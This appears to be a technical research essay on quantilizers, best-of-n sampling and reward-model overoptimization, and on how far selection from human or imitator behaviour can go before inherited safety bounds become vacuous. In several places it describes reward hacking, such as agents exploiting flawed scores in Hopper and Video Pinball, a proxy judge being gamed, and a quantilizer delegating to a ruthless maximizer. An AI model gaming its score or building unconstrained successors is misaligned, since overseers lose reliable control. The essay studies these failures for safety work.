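| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly | 901 | 9 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Time upright plus distance | 3,835 | 38 | Clearly better, but only at q = 0.01 |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | 4 | Somewhat worse |

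In all three games, the quantilizers got better true scores than reinforcement learning agents trained to maximize the flawed score. The reinforcement learner in Hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the one in Video Pinball kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers forever. Quantilizing avoided the worst failures, but in two of the three games it did no better than imitation.

A likely reason is the shortage of data. Selecting the top 1% takes only 4.6 nats, but it left the Video Pinball network with four games to learn from, and a smaller q did not clearly raise even the flawed score. Video Pinball was also the only game for which Carey's theory offered a guarantee. The theory requires an upper limit on the part of the true score that the flawed score leaves out, and it applies to an exact quantilizer, not to a network trained on a few examples. Hopper had the most episodes, and people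 who leaned forward also tended to hop better, so either fact could explain its success.

Much stronger selection would require an impractical amount of play. Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper episodes in around four hours, at roughly a thousand per hour. At that rate, they would have needed more than eleven years of nonstop play to collect 100 episodes in the top one-millionth.

### Asking for a high return

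A decision transformer avoids this shortage because it learns from every episode and takes the desired total reward, or *return*, as an input. Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 in *Decision Transformer* and found that the returns it achieved rose with the returns they requested. In the Atari game Seaquest, it could even beat the best episode in its training data when asked for a higher return, though they described it as only sometimes capable of such extrapolation. Since no recorded episode had scored that much, the extra performance must come from how the network generalizes, not from selection.

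Asking a model for a high return can lower its average score if that return depends on luck, even when the return occurs in the data. Suppose a safe move always scores 5, while a gamble scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, and the demonstrators choose each half the time. A score of 10 then has a probability of one in 20 (3.0 nats). Everyone who scored 10 had gambled, so a model asked for 10 will always gamble and will average 1, compared with the demonstrators' average of 3. The model can control only its choice of move, which accounts for 0.7 of the 3.0 nats. The other 2.3 nats come from the luck of the gamble.

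In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) suggested testing such models by requesting each value of an imperfect score and measuring the true score that results. They left this test to future work and studied best-of-n and reinforcement learning instead.

### Where the true score turns down

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It compared pairs of answers from a language model, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by their proxy scores and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

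With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the average gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the first term, αd, grows with the square root of the divergence, like the ceiling for light tails. The second term is the damage from the proxy's errors. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β), half of what the first term alone would give. It falls to zero at d = α/β, which is four times as many nats as the peak. If best-of-n works best at 3 nats, then at 12 nats its answers are on average no better than unselected ones, although the density-ratio cap has grown from about 50 to more than 400,000.

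For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times as many nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting either score. They therefore advise against using KL to compare optimization methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

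Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples (5.9 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (10 nats).

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post from April 2022, reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

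The turning point depends mainly on the judge. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so selection against them could go further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. But when Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL. A better imitator starts from a higher level, but selecting against a weak judge becomes harmful at about the same point.

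Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy picked "A sponge". With 100 to 1,000 samples, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which the gold model rated below average. With 30,000, it picked a description of potholes, which the gold model rated above the sponge. The gold model is therefore also a questionable judge, and the experiment measures how far a small model's ratings depart from a large one's. Gao and colleagues note that their setup does not capture the separate gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

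### Newer work on imperfect judges

*Direct alignment* methods train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that their performance still rises and then falls. With GPT-4 as the judge, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted their win rates well, and a best-of-n curve, quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seems robust, but its exact formula does not.

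In the most thorough recent update, Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to determine cleanly. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers (8.0 nats) to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the peak, meaning the highest gold score across all sample sizes.

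For the smallest proxy, a curve in the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. The fit was nearly as good with exponential weighting instead of best-of-n, and somewhat worse with added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

Better judgment therefore takes many more comparisons. In their theoretical model, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37% if every answer in the stock is eligible. With 300,000 comparisons, selection beyond about 13 nats cannot help, and their own construction stops improving at about 7 nats. Both figures are well short of the 22.8 nats needed to select the best living person, although selection could help beyond these limits if the judge generalizes well.

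Two papers from 2025 study ways to stop selection near the peak, though neither method makes the judge more accurate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws one sample plus a random number of extra ones and keeps the best. If the average number of extra samples is μ, the density-ratio cap is 1 + μ. Because μ can be any positive number, it allows finer control over the strength of selection than a whole number of samples does. The paper shows that the method's expected score is very close to the highest possible at the same KL divergence. Aminian and colleagues studied the soft version of best-of-n, which chooses at random but favors high scores. In their theory and experiments, it reduced the damage from selecting too hard, especially when the proxy was poor.

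### Repeated sampling with a reliable checker

Some tasks have a nearly perfect way to check answers. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a good set of tests rejects most faulty programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of many samples is correct.

| Model | Task | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples | Number of samples |
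|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (mathematics word problems) | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (repairs to real software) | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |

With 5.5 nats of selection, a weaker model beat the best single-attempt system of 2024, which solved 43% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite. Pythia's 57% on MATH overstates its ability, because the benchmark checks only the final answer and a very small model will guess some short answers correctly in 10,000 attempts.

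These gains depend on the checker. On MATH, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose one answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the share answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

Brown and colleagues also found that the negative logarithm of average coverage roughly follows a *power law*, a·k^(−b) for k samples. This is puzzling because, on a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. When p is one in 1,000, that chance is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.7% after 5,000.

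Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential decline for Pythia models on each of 128 MATH problems. They then proved that the power law appears in the average if, and under mild conditions only if, enough problems have a tiny p. Suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is C·p^(b−1). For large k, the share of problems still unsolved is then about

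∫ (1 − p)^k · C·p^(b−1) dp ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function. The easy problems drop out quickly, and the rate at which the average improves depends on how many very hard ones remain.

A problem's difficulty can be measured by how rare a success is, as log(1/p) nats. The density above implies that the share of problems with difficulty above L nats falls exponentially, as e^(−bL). If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in samples halves the share of problems left unsolved, however many samples have already been drawn.

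The number of nats of selection differs from problem to problem, which matters for safety. If a system samples until a program passes its tests, the density-ratio cap is 1/p, where p is the fraction of samples that pass on that problem. Suppose one sampled program in a million contains a dangerous flaw that the tests miss. On a problem where half of all samples pass, at most two accepted programs in a million have the flaw. On a problem where one sample in 10,000 passes, at most one accepted program in 100 has it. The inherited guarantee therefore becomes weak only on the hardest problems.

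Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b by fitting a curve to the success rates of all problems, including those that no sample solved. On artificial data, their estimate had about a tenth of the usual error, but it is still an extrapolation for the hardest problems.

### Does reinforcement learning only select?

Developers now often train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This could teach a model new ways to reason, or just make the original *base model*'s good answers more frequent.

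*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the second view. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers, and training often narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. *Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning. That fits the arithmetic of selection, because distillation adds new demonstrators.

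*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because "beyond the base model" usually means beyond what a feasible number of samples can find. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every text some probability would eventually solve everything. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts (27.6 nats). Nobody would ever see it succeed. But three rounds of training that each made the solution 10,000 times likelier would bring its probability close to one, which would look like a new ability. If each round only selected, the total would still be 27.6 nats, and the density-ratio cap would be a trillion. But a curriculum of easier problems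 can also teach a general skill that transfers to the hard one. Counting solved problems does not distinguish selection from transfer, although the two have very different consequences for an inherited guarantee.

### Measuring the distance from people

These language-model experiments all measure selection relative to a model, which is an imperfect stand-in for a human distribution. Some of the models, such as the two whose names end in "Instruct", had been further trained to follow instructions. Others are much worse than people at the task. The Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts each, although the problems were written for human contestants. An answer that is very rare for a model may therefore be ordinary for a person, or vice versa. A bound based on the model's own rate of catastrophe remains valid, but one cannot simply substitute the human rate.

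Chess and Go offer a better comparison, since there are records of millions of human moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) started with networks that imitate people. The chess network had learned from roughly 10 million online games between players rated 1900 to 1999, and the Go network from about 73,000 professional games. The paper then added a short search, which looks ahead through 50 positions and favors moves that lead to good ones. A constant, c, sets how strongly the search also favors moves to which the network gives high probability. The paper measured how often the network with search predicted the move a person had played, and how well it scored against the network alone.

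| Setting | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: score against the imitator | Go: human moves predicted | Go: score against the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 50% | 57.8% | 50% |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

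As c falls to 2, play becomes both stronger and more human. This is possible because the imitator was weaker than the people it learned from. Jacob and colleagues put the chess network hundreds of rating points below the people it imitated, probably because people plan ahead and the network does not. A score of 88% corresponds to about 350 Elo points, so the search may only have restored the strength lost in imitation. They did not test this against human opponents.

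Lowering c below 2 makes the model stronger but less like people. Jacob and colleagues also measured the average negative log probability that each version gave to the human moves, using a smoothed form of the search's choices. Differences in this number equal differences in the KL divergence from people to the model, the reverse of the direction used to measure rarity. In chess, it was 1.440 nats per move without search, 1.418 at c = 2 and 1.529 at c = 0.5. Going from no search to c = 2 added about 350 Elo points against the imitator and lowered the number by 0.022 nats per move. Going from c = 2 to c = 0.5 added about 145 more points but raised the number by 0.11 nats per move, or 4.4 nats over a game of 40 moves.

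For comparison, Jacob and colleagues tested versions of the Go program KataGo ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level. These versions predicted only 35% to 43% of professional moves, so training for strength alone produced much less humanlike play than the search did.

Results in the board game Diplomacy were less favorable. Seven players give their orders at the same time, and in the version tested they cannot talk to each other. Jacob and colleagues built a search that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty of λ for each nat of divergence from the imitator. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as high. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than a search with no penalty. It also predicted human orders better than that search did, but worse than the imitator.

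They also proved that with enough search the divergence at each decision is at most D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. A bound of 1,000 nats allows almost any play, so at λ = 0.001 the only evidence that play stayed close to human is the measurements.

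## When does the inherited safety guarantee become vacuous?

An inherited safety guarantee can become too loose to be informative, like the limit of 1,000 nats in Diplomacy. Once the guarantee's upper limit on the probability of catastrophe reaches 1, the true probability can be anything from negligible to certain.

By Bayes' rule, the exact probability of a catastrophe (B) after selecting on a condition A of probability p is

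Q(B) = P(B) · P(A given B) / p.

P(A given B) is the share of catastrophes that meet the condition. We usually don't know this share, so we assume that all catastrophes meet the condition, which gives the bound P(B)/p.

Suppose an imitator learns to drive from recorded taxi trips, and we keep only the fastest 1% on each route. This removes every crash that stops the taxi, because a trip with such a crash is never among the fastest. Drivers are presumably just as likely to copy down a passenger's bank details on a fast trip as on any other, so P(A given B) equals p and the risk stays at P(B) however strict the selection is. But if 30% of pedestrian deaths happen on the fastest 1% of trips, selection makes such a death 30 times as likely.

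The worst case is most plausible when the catastrophe itself produces the high score. For example, a student who breaks into the school's computer to change a grade will nearly always have a top grade. Delegating a task to a ruthless maximizer is similar. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper suggests that a quantilizer will avoid this if its trusted distribution makes such delegation bizarre. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method in the agents it builds. The cap still applies to delegation, but a maximizer would score so well that nearly every act of delegating to one would meet the condition for selection, and the risk would be multiplied by almost 1/p.

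### A base rate of one in a billion

Suppose that one in a billion behaviors is catastrophic before selection and that scores follow a bell curve. The table shows the bound at several thresholds, and then the actual risk under three assumptions about the scores of catastrophic behaviors. In all three, those scores also follow a bell curve, but with twice the standard deviation, a mean one standard deviation higher, or a mean one standard deviation lower.

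| Threshold, standard deviations | Selection probability p | Bound P(B)/p | Actual risk: twice the spread | Actual risk: higher mean | Actual risk: lower mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.35% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1 (vacuous) | 0.14% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |

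At six standard deviations, the bound rules nothing out, although the actual risk in these examples is between about one in 700 and one in a trillion. A vacuous bound therefore means that the base rate alone no longer provides any assurance, but it is not evidence of danger. Getting assurance then requires learning something about P(A given B) or testing the selected behavior directly.

*Embedded Agency* warns that stronger quantilizing will seem to improve performance "until (possibly sudden) failure". The table shows how this could happen. If the catastrophic behaviors have the highest scores, the actual risk equals the bound. Catastrophes then make up about one in 30,000 samples at a threshold of four standard deviations, one in 290 at five, and almost all samples at six.

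The guarantee becomes vacuous at the same rarity under any score distribution, but the score at that rarity varies enormously between distributions. The next table gives the lowest surviving score as a multiple of the median, with the base rate fixed at one in a billion.

| Score distribution | When the bound is 1% | When the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (standard deviation 15% of the median) | 1.8 | 1.9 |
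| Exponential | 23 | 30 |
| Log-normal (σ = 1) | 180 | 400 |
| Pareto (a = 2) | 2,200 | 22,000 |

If the score has a Pareto tail, we can multiply it by thousands before the guarantee becomes vacuous. But if the base rate is one in a billion, selecting the best of 8 billion people makes the guarantee vacuous whatever the distribution, because a one-in-8-billion selection is rarer than the base rate.

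### Taylor's guarantee

So far we have treated catastrophe as yes-or-no, but Taylor's theorem covers hidden harms of any size. In Carey's notation, an action's performance is U + I, where U is the explicit reward (the score) and I is the *implicit reward*, meaning everything of value that the score leaves out. D is the distribution of demonstrations, which we have called P. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if I averages at least −k under D. Intuitively, a teacher may forget to put something into the score, but must then demonstrate it properly.

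Suppose first that the implicit reward is never positive, so that the score can only flatter an action. A q-quantilizer then satisfies

average of (U + I) ≥ average of U − k/q,

with both averages taken over the quantilizer's own actions. The proof takes one step. The quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators do, so its average hidden cost is at most 1/q times theirs. If each catastrophe has a hidden cost of 1 and nothing else has any, k is P(B), and the theorem gives the earlier bound on probability.

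The formula also shows how far to select. Lowering q a little discards the lowest-scoring survivors, which raises the guaranteed total as long as those survivors score less than that total. The best threshold M is therefore equal to the guaranteed total itself, and it satisfies

average under D of max(U − M, 0) = k.

If the base rate is again one in a billion and a catastrophe is as bad as losing a million standard deviations of score, then k is 0.001. For a bell curve, the best threshold is then about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, or the top 1 in 300. Selecting harder than that lowers the guaranteed total, even though the bound on the *probability* of catastrophe does not become vacuous until six standard deviations. For a Pareto score with index 2 and a minimum of 1, the same k puts the best threshold at 1,000, or the top one in a million. The worse a catastrophe is, the earlier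 one should stop, so the point where the probability bound reaches 1 is a poor guide to how hard to select.

Carey extends the theorem to implicit rewards that can be positive, up to a limit c. The guaranteed total then falls by a further (1/q − 1)·c. Suppose half of a firm's trades have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100. They average zero, so k is 0 and the demonstrators look perfectly safe. If the harmful trades have the higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 makes only harmful trades and loses 100 every time, which is the worst the formula allows. As MIRI notes in its summary, quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

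### Why no strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that k/q is the best possible guarantee for someone who knows only k. Any strategy whose largest density ratio is 1/q multiplies the probability of some action by 1/q. In Carey's version of the proof, an adversary puts the entire hidden cost on that action. If people take the action with probability d, its hidden cost can be k/d without raising their average above k. The strategy takes it with probability d/q, so the strategy's average hidden cost is k/q. Among strategies with the same largest ratio, the quantilizer has the highest explicit reward.

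If a strategy ever takes an action that people never take, the adversary can make its expected loss arbitrarily large, because the demonstrations carry no information about that action. Carey points out that some seemingly cautious methods also fail this way, such as choosing the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to the demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, humans take any single action with probability zero, even an ordinary one, so a system that always takes the same action has an unbounded density ratio and no guarantee.

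Knowing more about catastrophes can improve the guarantee. Suppose an investigator collects a representative sample of 300 catastrophes and finds that none meets the selection condition. With 95% confidence, P(A given B) is then at most about 1%. This lowers the bound by a factor of 100, which offsets 4.6 nats of selection. But it is hard to know that the sample is representative, because investigators may have missed the catastrophes that score best.

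### Hidden gains and losses without limit

Carey also worked out what happens under other assumptions about the implicit reward.

| Hidden losses | Hidden gains | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Limited | Quantilizing |
| Limited | Unlimited | Pure imitation or pure maximization |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Pure imitation |

If no hidden loss can exceed c, a maximizer can guarantee the highest available score minus c, and an imitator can guarantee the demonstrators' average score minus k. Carey shows that any strategy in between has a guarantee no better than a weighted average of these two, so its guarantee never exceeds the better of the two. The adversary puts a huge hidden gain on the action that the strategy neglects most, which keeps the demonstrators' average acceptable even though every other action carries the maximum loss.

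If both gains and losses are unlimited, any departure from imitation loses its guarantee. A strategy that differs from the demonstrators' must take some action more often than they do and another less often. The adversary puts a hidden loss on the first action and a hidden gain on the second, sized so that the demonstrators average zero. Suppose people take each of two actions 1% of the time, and selection doubles the frequency of one and eliminates the other. If the loss and the gain are each 100α, the two actions contribute zero to people's average and −2α to the selected system's, and α can be arbitrarily large. Even rejecting only the worst 1% of essays loses the guarantee.

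This removes only the guarantee on total performance. It does not affect the bound on the probability of catastrophe, because that bound counts catastrophes regardless of how bad they are or what else was lost.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* wrote that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden cost of each action, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Taylor's theorem requires a limit only on the *average* hidden cost of the demonstrations, together with the hidden gains. The commenter still has a point in practice, because someone has to estimate that average, and no number of harmless demonstrations can establish a limit on it if the hidden cost of an unseen action could be arbitrarily large.

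### How low a base rate can the evidence support?

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. The most direct way to estimate it is to count the catastrophes in a large sample of demonstrations. If the base rate of catastrophe is b, the probability of finding none in N independent demonstrations is (1 − b)^N, which is 5% when b is about 3/N. Finding none therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the base rate is at most about 3/N.

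Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of AI models and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. AdvBench, a test set of typical size, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model handles all 520 safely, the rule excludes only failure rates above about 0.6%.

Substituting 3/N for P(B) gives a tested bound of 3/(Np). This bound reaches 1 and becomes vacuous when p falls to 3/N, at which point only about three of the N demonstrations meet the selection condition.

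| Clean demonstrations, N | Supported base rate, 3/N | Nats of selection before the bound is vacuous | The same threshold on a bell curve, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.7 | 4.5 |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 19.6 | 5.8 |
| 1 trillion | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 26.5 | 6.9 |

It would take 3 billion harmless demonstrations to support the base rate of one in a billion from the earlier example. Bounding the probability of harm at 1% for behavior as rare as that of the best living person would take 2.4 trillion. Even if all 380 games in Carey's Video Pinball experiment had been harmless, the bound for the top 1% would have been 79%.

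If we keep only the Np demonstrations that meet the condition and apply the rule of three to them, we get 3/(Np), the same as the tested bound. Counting catastrophes among all the demonstrations therefore gives no more assurance about selected behavior than counting them among the selected ones. The inherited guarantee is worth more than direct inspection only if our knowledge of P(B) comes from something other than counting catastrophes in the demonstrations.

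History is one such source, but for a system in charge of weapons, the relevant record covers only the few people who have been in charge of them. Nobody has attacked a city with a nuclear weapon since 1945, a period of roughly 10¹⁴ person-days. If we count all of those days, the rule of three puts the base rate at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per person-day, and multiplying by 8 billion still gives only 0.02%. But nearly all of those days belong to people who had no nuclear weapon to use.

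The evidence is similarly weaker when demonstrations are not independent. If most catastrophes come from a few malicious people, a million demonstrations by a thousand people are closer to a thousand independent observations than to a million, and they support a base rate of about 0.3%. Demonstrators may also behave better because they know they are being recorded.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. After 520 clean tests, the odds in favor of the higher rate fall to 0.77 times what they were. Even 100,000 clean tests cannot halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are adequate for common harms and fall short by orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

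A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones provides much more evidence per trial. If an attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts in the example above. Such a test must deliberately elicit the danger. People who supply demonstrations do not normally submit to such tests, but an imitator can be attacked any number of times, before or after selection.

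### Estimating rarer failures

Two recent lines of work try to measure failures that ordinary sampling would miss. In the first, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million runs. They generated school mathematics problems from templates with adjustable names and numbers, and found that a model's failures cluster. In one juggling template, 82% of one model's wrong answers involved the fraction 2/7. Their method finds some failures, shifts the sampling towards the values that occur in them, and repeats. To correct for the shift, it weights each failure by the ratio of its original probability to its new one.

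In the best case, this method reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 156. If the same reduction were possible for catastrophes, it would support about 5 more nats of selection. But the method needs some failures to start from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few observed failures. Catastrophes at a rate of one in a billion are much harder to find than wrong answers at a rate of one in several thousand.

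The probability of a rare output can sometimes be estimated without finding an example. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) tests methods for estimating how often a model will produce a particular token on random inputs, even if it never does so in testing. One method records the scores that the model gives to all possible next tokens for each of n inputs. It then splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so a million samples could in principle detect probabilities down to about one in a trillion. That would double the detectable rarity from 13.8 to 27.6 nats.

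The estimate's accuracy depends on how independently the two parts vary, and a single token is a much simpler event than a catastrophe. The method also requires access to a network's internal scores, so it could measure the base rate for an imitator but not for the people it imitates.

### Do power and safety trade off one for one?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn argued that power and danger rise together. The example was a single sample from a model of a good person, which is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Jermyn also argued that heavier selection is riskier because it favors actions that are rare among humans, which weakens the formal guarantee, and because it favors more capable agents, who can do more damage. In the exact formula, the first reason is the division by p, and the second is a reason to expect P(A given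 B) to be larger than p.

The trade is one for one only in the sense that each nat of selection adds exactly one nat to the logarithm of the bound. The performance gained per nat depends on the tail of the score, and the effect on the actual risk depends on P(A given B). In the table of actual risks, going from three to six standard deviations multiplied the bound by more than a million. It multiplied the actual risk by 17 when catastrophes scored higher than average, and reduced the risk when they scored lower. Jermyn's argument is strongest for tasks where success and disaster require the same rare ability, such as designing a virus.

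The commenter who expected statistical filtering to matter less than the safety of the training distribution is probably right when selection is mild. The logarithm of the bound is log P(B) + log(1/p), so underestimating the base rate P(B) by a factor of 1,000 does as much harm as 6.9 nats of selection. Selecting the top 1% takes only 4.6 nats, and nobody knows the base rate of catastrophe to within a factor of 100. But filtering is hard to dismiss at 22.8 nats, which corresponds to selecting the best living person and multiplies the bound by 8 billion.

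The rarity also depends on what counts as selection. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), a note on the Alignment Forum, Carey treated a language model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the user's prompt, and he called any quantilizer guarantee very weak because this q is very low. Suppose a 50-word prompt asks for a tomato soup recipe, and each word has a probability of one in 50 given the words before it. The prompt's probability is then about 10⁻⁸⁵, a rarity of 196 nats. Dividing any conceivable base rate of harm by that probability gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. Yet soup recipes are harmless, because dangerous texts hardly ever begin with a request for soup.

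The bound is weak here because it compares the recipe with all human writing. A better comparison is with what people write when asked for a recipe, and relative to that distribution the prompt uses no nats. This works only for prompts that describe situations people have been in. If the prompt also requires a better recipe than any cook has ever written, that requirement uses nats, and people's record with ordinary recipes gives less assurance.

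Another critic dismissed quantilizers as just another kind of optimizer, arguing that a quantilizer with selection probability p is about as powerful as a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in log₂(1/p) bits. For p = 1 in 8 billion, that is 33 bits, about as much as a computer uses to store four letters.

The argument has to show that a quantilizer and an optimizer limited to about n bits of output can each roughly match the other. If the trusted distribution gives every strategy with an n-bit description a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, the best of these strategies makes up a share of about 2⁻ⁿ by itself, so a quantilizer that selects the top 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well. Conversely, a list of somewhat more than 2ⁿ strategies drawn from the trusted distribution almost certainly contains one from the top 2⁻ⁿ. An optimizer needs only about n bits to identify it, plus a fixed number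 to describe how to generate the list. The critic concluded that quantilizing was a failure, because researchers had already found that restricting an AI's output was an unsatisfactory way to control it.

The comparison is a useful warning about distributions that favor short descriptions. If a catastrophic plan takes 30 bits to describe, such a distribution gives it a probability of about 2⁻³⁰, and the guarantee becomes vacuous at 30 bits of selection. But the probability of a plan under human behavior does not track the length of its description. "Burn down the school" is a short plan that almost nobody carries out. A quantilizer over human behavior may therefore be much weaker than an optimizer with the same number of bits, and safer for that reason. The other direction of the argument does hold for human behavior, but an optimizer that picks from a list of 2ⁿ human samples is doing best-of-N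 sampling with N = 2ⁿ, which caps the density ratio at 2ⁿ.

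## What does a learned imitator produce when asked for something no human would do?

The inherited guarantee applies to selection from human behavior, but developers have to select from a learned imitator, which never matches people exactly. The imitator also assigns some probability to other things, such as the output of computer programs, text from corrupted web pages, or behavior that nobody has ever shown. These can be too rare to notice in ordinary samples and still make up nearly everything that survives strong selection.

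Suppose people produce a certain result with probability 10⁻¹², a rarity of 27.6 nats. The imitator nearly always behaves like a person, but with probability 10⁻⁶ it behaves like another source, which achieves the result half the time. The probability that an unselected sample achieves the result is then

0.999999 · 10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶ · 0.5 ≈ 5 · 10⁻⁷.

If we keep only the samples that achieve it, all but about two in a million come from the other source. The measured rarity is log(1/(5 · 10⁻⁷)), or 14.5 nats. The table shows the same calculation for easier results, again on the assumption that the other source succeeds half the time.

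| Probability that a person achieves the result | Rarity among people, nats | Rarity measured on the imitator, nats | Share of selected samples from the other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 13.4 | 33% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 20.7 | 14.5 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 27.6 | 14.5 | 99.9998% |

The other source produces most of the successful outputs once the human probability of success falls below the source's weight times its success rate. Beyond that point, the measured rarity stays at about 14.5 nats, however rare the result is among people. A low measured rarity therefore does not show that an output is human-like. If success on a much harder request is no rarer than on an easier one, there is reason to suspect that the outputs no longer come from the human part of the model.

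The bound P(B)/p can therefore badly understate the risk when it combines the *human* base rate of catastrophe with the imitator's p. With a human base rate of one in a billion, the bound is 0.2%. But if a tenth of the other source's successes are catastrophic, the real risk after selection is 10%. Testing would probably miss this, because such a catastrophe would occur only about once in 20 million unselected samples.

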